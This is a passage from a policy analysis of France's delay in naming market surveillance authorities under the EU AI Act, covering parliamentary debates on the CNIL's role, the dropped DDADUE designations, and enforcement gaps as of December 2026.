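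*EU AI Act Implementation* also offers the best reply to the critics, which is that the draft creates no new authority, so most companies would deal with their usual regulator. This is clearly right for makers of lifts and medical scanners, and for banks' financial services. It also holds fairly well for a bank that uses several kinds of AI. The bank would answer to the ACPR for credit scores, the CNIL for recruitment software, and the DGCCRF and Arcom for its customer chatbot, but it probably already deals with all of them except Arcom. The reply is weaker for a start-up that sells one assessment program to schools, training centres and employers. The start-up may have no usual regulator beyond the CNIL, and it would also have to satisfy the DGCCRF.

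## What Parliament did, and where the designation stands

The September 2025 scheme needed a law, but Parliament had already started arguing about the CNIL's role in AI over the economic simplification bill, which the government submitted in April 2024. Article 23 of the bill required the CNIL to take "innovation issues" into account in all its work.

The Sénat, the upper house, examined the bill first and added two passages on AI. In the wording that the Assemblée nationale (2026) printed before the final vote, one would have the CNIL promote AI innovation that is "respectful of the right to privacy" and of personal data. The other would have it encourage attention to innovation in data processing, "notably in the area of algorithms and artificial intelligence". Both address the old complaint that the CNIL is too rigid. Neither makes it a market surveillance authority or settles who enforces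 the AI Act.

In March 2025 a special committee of the Assemblée nationale adopted an amendment against these additions. In *Amendement n° CS224*, Terlier and Bothorel (2025) argued that they were premature because the AI Act already defined part of the CNIL's role and a law would have to set the powers of all the French authorities by 2 August 2025. They also called the additions redundant, since the article already covered innovation in everything the CNIL did, and objected that nobody had defined "respectful" innovation. The amendment deleted only the words on algorithms and AI at the end of the second passage, although its reasoning covered both passages.

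Deputies from La France insoumise, a left-wing party, wanted to delete the whole article. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, they called it useless at best and harmful at worst. They later pointed out that the CNIL already handled about 1,600 requests for advice a year.

Terlier and Bothorel had a reasonable case in March 2025 against legislating on the CNIL and AI, because a law allocating all the powers was expected within a few months. But that law did not come, and the Sénat's wording was restored. A joint committee of deputies and senators agreed on a common text in January 2026, with both AI passages in Article 23. The two chambers passed it on 14 and 15 April.

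The Constitutional Council, which can strike down laws that breach the constitution, ruled on the text on 21 May. It rejected 23 of the 84 articles entirely and two in part, according to CNGTC's *Loi de simplification de la vie économique*, a summary for commercial court clerks. One of the rejected articles was number 23, but Parliament had renumbered the text by then, and this one concerned online meetings of private companies. The Council rejected it, and the only other rejected article the summary describes, because they had no link with the original bill. The CNIL article was in the original bill, so it probably survived in the law of 26 May 2026, but it gives the CNIL no power to enforce the AI Act.

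### The bill that lost its AI provisions

France could have named its authorities before the August 2025 deadline in the DDADUE law of 30 April 2025, one of the periodic laws that adapt French legislation to several EU texts at once. That law did not settle the matter, and the government prepared the designation for the next DDADUE bill instead. Arcep gave its opinion on parts of the draft bill on 4 September, a month after the deadline and five days before the economy ministry published its chart.

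The draft named the French authorities and also contained inspection powers, such as those for radio equipment, which they need as much as the designation.

Bill no. 118, which the government submitted to the Sénat in November 2025, no longer named the AI authorities. *EU AI Act Implementation* reports that an earlier version adapted French law to the Act and made the designations official, but that the government withdrew the designations before the bill went to Parliament. Its source is an article by Contexte, a French political news service, whose headline gave "transposition deadlines" as the reason and said that France would finish regulating AI later.

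An EU directive generally has little effect on companies until a state transposes it, meaning writes it into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so most of it applies without this step. Ministers in a hurry may therefore have thought the AI provisions could wait. A plan for seventeen authorities, with the CNIL's role in dispute, might also have slowed the rest of the bill. But the AI designation was already three months late by then, so the deadlines help explain the government's priorities but do less to justify them.

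The AI provisions would have fit well in the bill, which names the French authorities for other directly applicable EU regulations, according to a committee summary (Sénat, 2026). The AI Act needed the same kind of designation. The committee adopted 135 amendments, mostly to improve the drafting, and the full chamber passed the bill on 18 February 2026. Parliament could in principle have restored the AI provisions by amendment, but no designation is known to have followed.

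### The December 2025 hearing

On 17 December 2025, about a month after the government submitted the bill, the Assemblée's law committee questioned Denis, the CNIL's chair. Kasbarian asked her how some twenty bodies would divide the work and how the CNIL would carry out its share if Parliament confirmed it. That share would include control of the exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric identification.

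Denis had already told the committee that the CNIL would have to develop a doctrine on the proper use of AI in each of its sectors, as well as inspect and punish. To show that it could, she cited its AI department and the advice it had given, at Parliament's request, to suppliers of the video-analysis algorithms for the 2024 Paris Olympics. She did not expect the French rules to go further than EU law required.

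According to the Assemblée nationale, Denis said that the CNIL might work with the DGCCRF on subjects connected with employment, but the DGCCRF and DGE's chart assigned employment to the CNIL alone. She was probably thinking of vocational training, which the chart assigned to the DGCCRF. If the head of the CNIL could confuse the two areas, a small company could easily do the same.

She was clearer about resources, saying that without more of them the CNIL could not fully meet the expectations of companies, public bodies and citizens. In 2024 and 2025 it had carried out 628 inspections, answered 2,679 requests for advice and received 31,655 requests to check files, such as police records, that people cannot consult directly. The AI Act would add to this work. Five months later, the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) included a section on the resources the regulator needed for its new tasks.

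### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, France still appears to have no market surveillance authority under the AI Act. No known law, decree or notification to the Commission names one. The law firm Bird & Bird's guide, *Is there a specific enacted legislation regulating AI in your jurisdiction?*, also says France has not made the designation Article 70 requires.

The European Commission's April 2026 list of contact points has a blank for France. The blank alone is weak evidence about the status of France's designation, because the Commission was still examining notifications and the entries for 18 other countries, including Germany, were also blank. With most of the list empty, it would be awkward for the Commission to open infringement proceedings against France alone.

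Of the eight countries with an entry, three (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) had not yet finally adopted their choices, and the Commission marked them with an asterisk. Slovenia had put forward its communications regulator and Spain a specialised AI agency. France had made an equally provisional choice, the DGCCRF, in September 2025 but had no entry, so the government had probably not put the DGCCRF forward in Brussels.

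In mid-2026 the French government created Ariane, an authority for AI and digital systems in the public administration, by decree, but its job is different from inspecting the AI systems that companies sell. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* reports that Ariane takes over from Dinum, the government's digital directorate, and will shape how public institutions use AI.

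### What France can enforce without a designation

The AI Act, including its transparency duties, still binds companies in France. But no French authority appears able to investigate breaches, order a system off the market or impose fines under the Act. A customer or competitor could probably still rely on a breach in a civil case, but would have to gather evidence without an authority's power to demand documents.

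The EU continues to enforce the Act from Brussels. The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority for the systems it supervises, and these include remote and on-site inspections, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle*. France cannot make full use of these powers because it has neither an authority to request a Commission investigation nor a contact point to send the request.

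The same problem affects the three bodies that France named under Article 77 to protect fundamental rights. They depend on the market surveillance authority for companies' documents, so they currently have nobody to ask for them. This matters little for now, because the documents concern Annex III systems, whose main obligations do not apply yet.

Authorities in other countries can act on their own markets. If the Irish authority restricted a system, it would have to inform the Commission and the other member states. Users in France would benefit only if the provider changed the system everywhere or a French regulator could act under another law.

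### What the CNIL and the DGCCRF can already do

The CNIL's powers under the GDPR cover a good deal of AI. It imposed 148 penalties in 2024 and 2025, with fines totalling more than €535 million, though most of its work has nothing to do with AI. During the Paris Olympics it received about twenty complaints and carried out about ten inspections, some of them of cameras that used algorithms to analyse crowds. It checked the interior ministry and public transport operators and found no breaches.

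Denis also cited Meta as an example of pressure on a large company. Meta now tells users when it trains AI on their data from some of its services, and offers them a form to object. She said this followed a tough confrontation over the GDPR, in which Meta's access to 450 million European consumers was at stake.

The CNIL can already investigate an employer that monitors its call-centre staff's voices for irritation, because voice recordings are personal data. But the CNIL would have to show that the employer broke data protection law, for instance by monitoring staff excessively. Under the AI Act's ban, it usually wouldn't have to show this, and the maximum fine is higher.

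The GDPR also gives the CNIL little power over a supplier that sells software but never handles the data. The CNIL can order an employer to stop processing its staff's data, but that order doesn't cover the supplier's other customers. Under the AI Act, an authority could order the supplier to withdraw the product, which would protect the staff of every customer.

Accuracy is another weak point. Denis reported that the cameras tested for the Olympics raised false alarms in 50 to 70% of cases when used to detect weapons or people who had fallen. The CNIL can consider such failures when judging whether surveillance is proportionate, but it cannot use the GDPR to set a general performance standard for software.

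Under consumer and product safety law, the DGCCRF could act against a dangerous talking toy without invoking the AI Act. It could also pursue a shop that passed its chatbot off as a human adviser, if this misled customers in a way that affected what they bought. The AI Act's transparency duty is easier to enforce because the authority does not have to prove any effect on customers. It only has to show that customers were not told they were dealing with AI and that this was not obvious.

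The gap is therefore probably smallest for the prohibitions that the scheme gave to the CNIL, because scraping faces or reading emotions at work nearly always involves personal data. It is larger for manipulation and for the labelling of synthetic content, where the scheme relied on the DGCCRF and Arcom. A company that fails to mark AI-generated images of imaginary people breaks the AI Act, but may not break any other law that a French regulator enforces.

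The CNIL planned several measures for the rest of 2026 to help organisations comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act, according to MLex's *French data watchdog announces support plan to implement GDPR, AI Act* (2026). However, the CNIL cannot yet penalise a company that ignores its advice on the AI Act.

### What a new bill would face

The high-risk rules for Annex III start in December 2027, which leaves about a year. The simplification bill took just over two years, despite an accelerated procedure. A DDADUE bill can move faster. The Sénat passed the last one about three months after the government submitted it. The government could meet the 2027 date, but probably only if it submits a text soon.

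It would also have to reconsider the shared entries in its chart. On 25 June 2026, in a case involving the telecoms company Orange, the Constitutional Council struck down provisions that let three authorities, including the CNIL and the DGCCRF, enforce the same ban on unsolicited marketing. Hogan Lovells' *The constitutional censure of the cumulative enforcement regime of Article L. 34-5* calls this "cumulative enforcement".

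The decision did not concern AI, but the scheme has some of the same features. The CNIL and the DGCCRF would both enforce the ban on social scoring, for example, and the DGCCRF and Arcom would both enforce the rules on deepfakes. The Conseil d'État thought in 2022 that double penalties would be lawful, but it was considering a company that broke two laws with different aims. A scheme that let two regulators punish the same breach of the same article would be harder to defend. A new bill could reduce the risk by stating which regulator acts in which cases, or by preventing the second from imposing a penalty once the first has done so.
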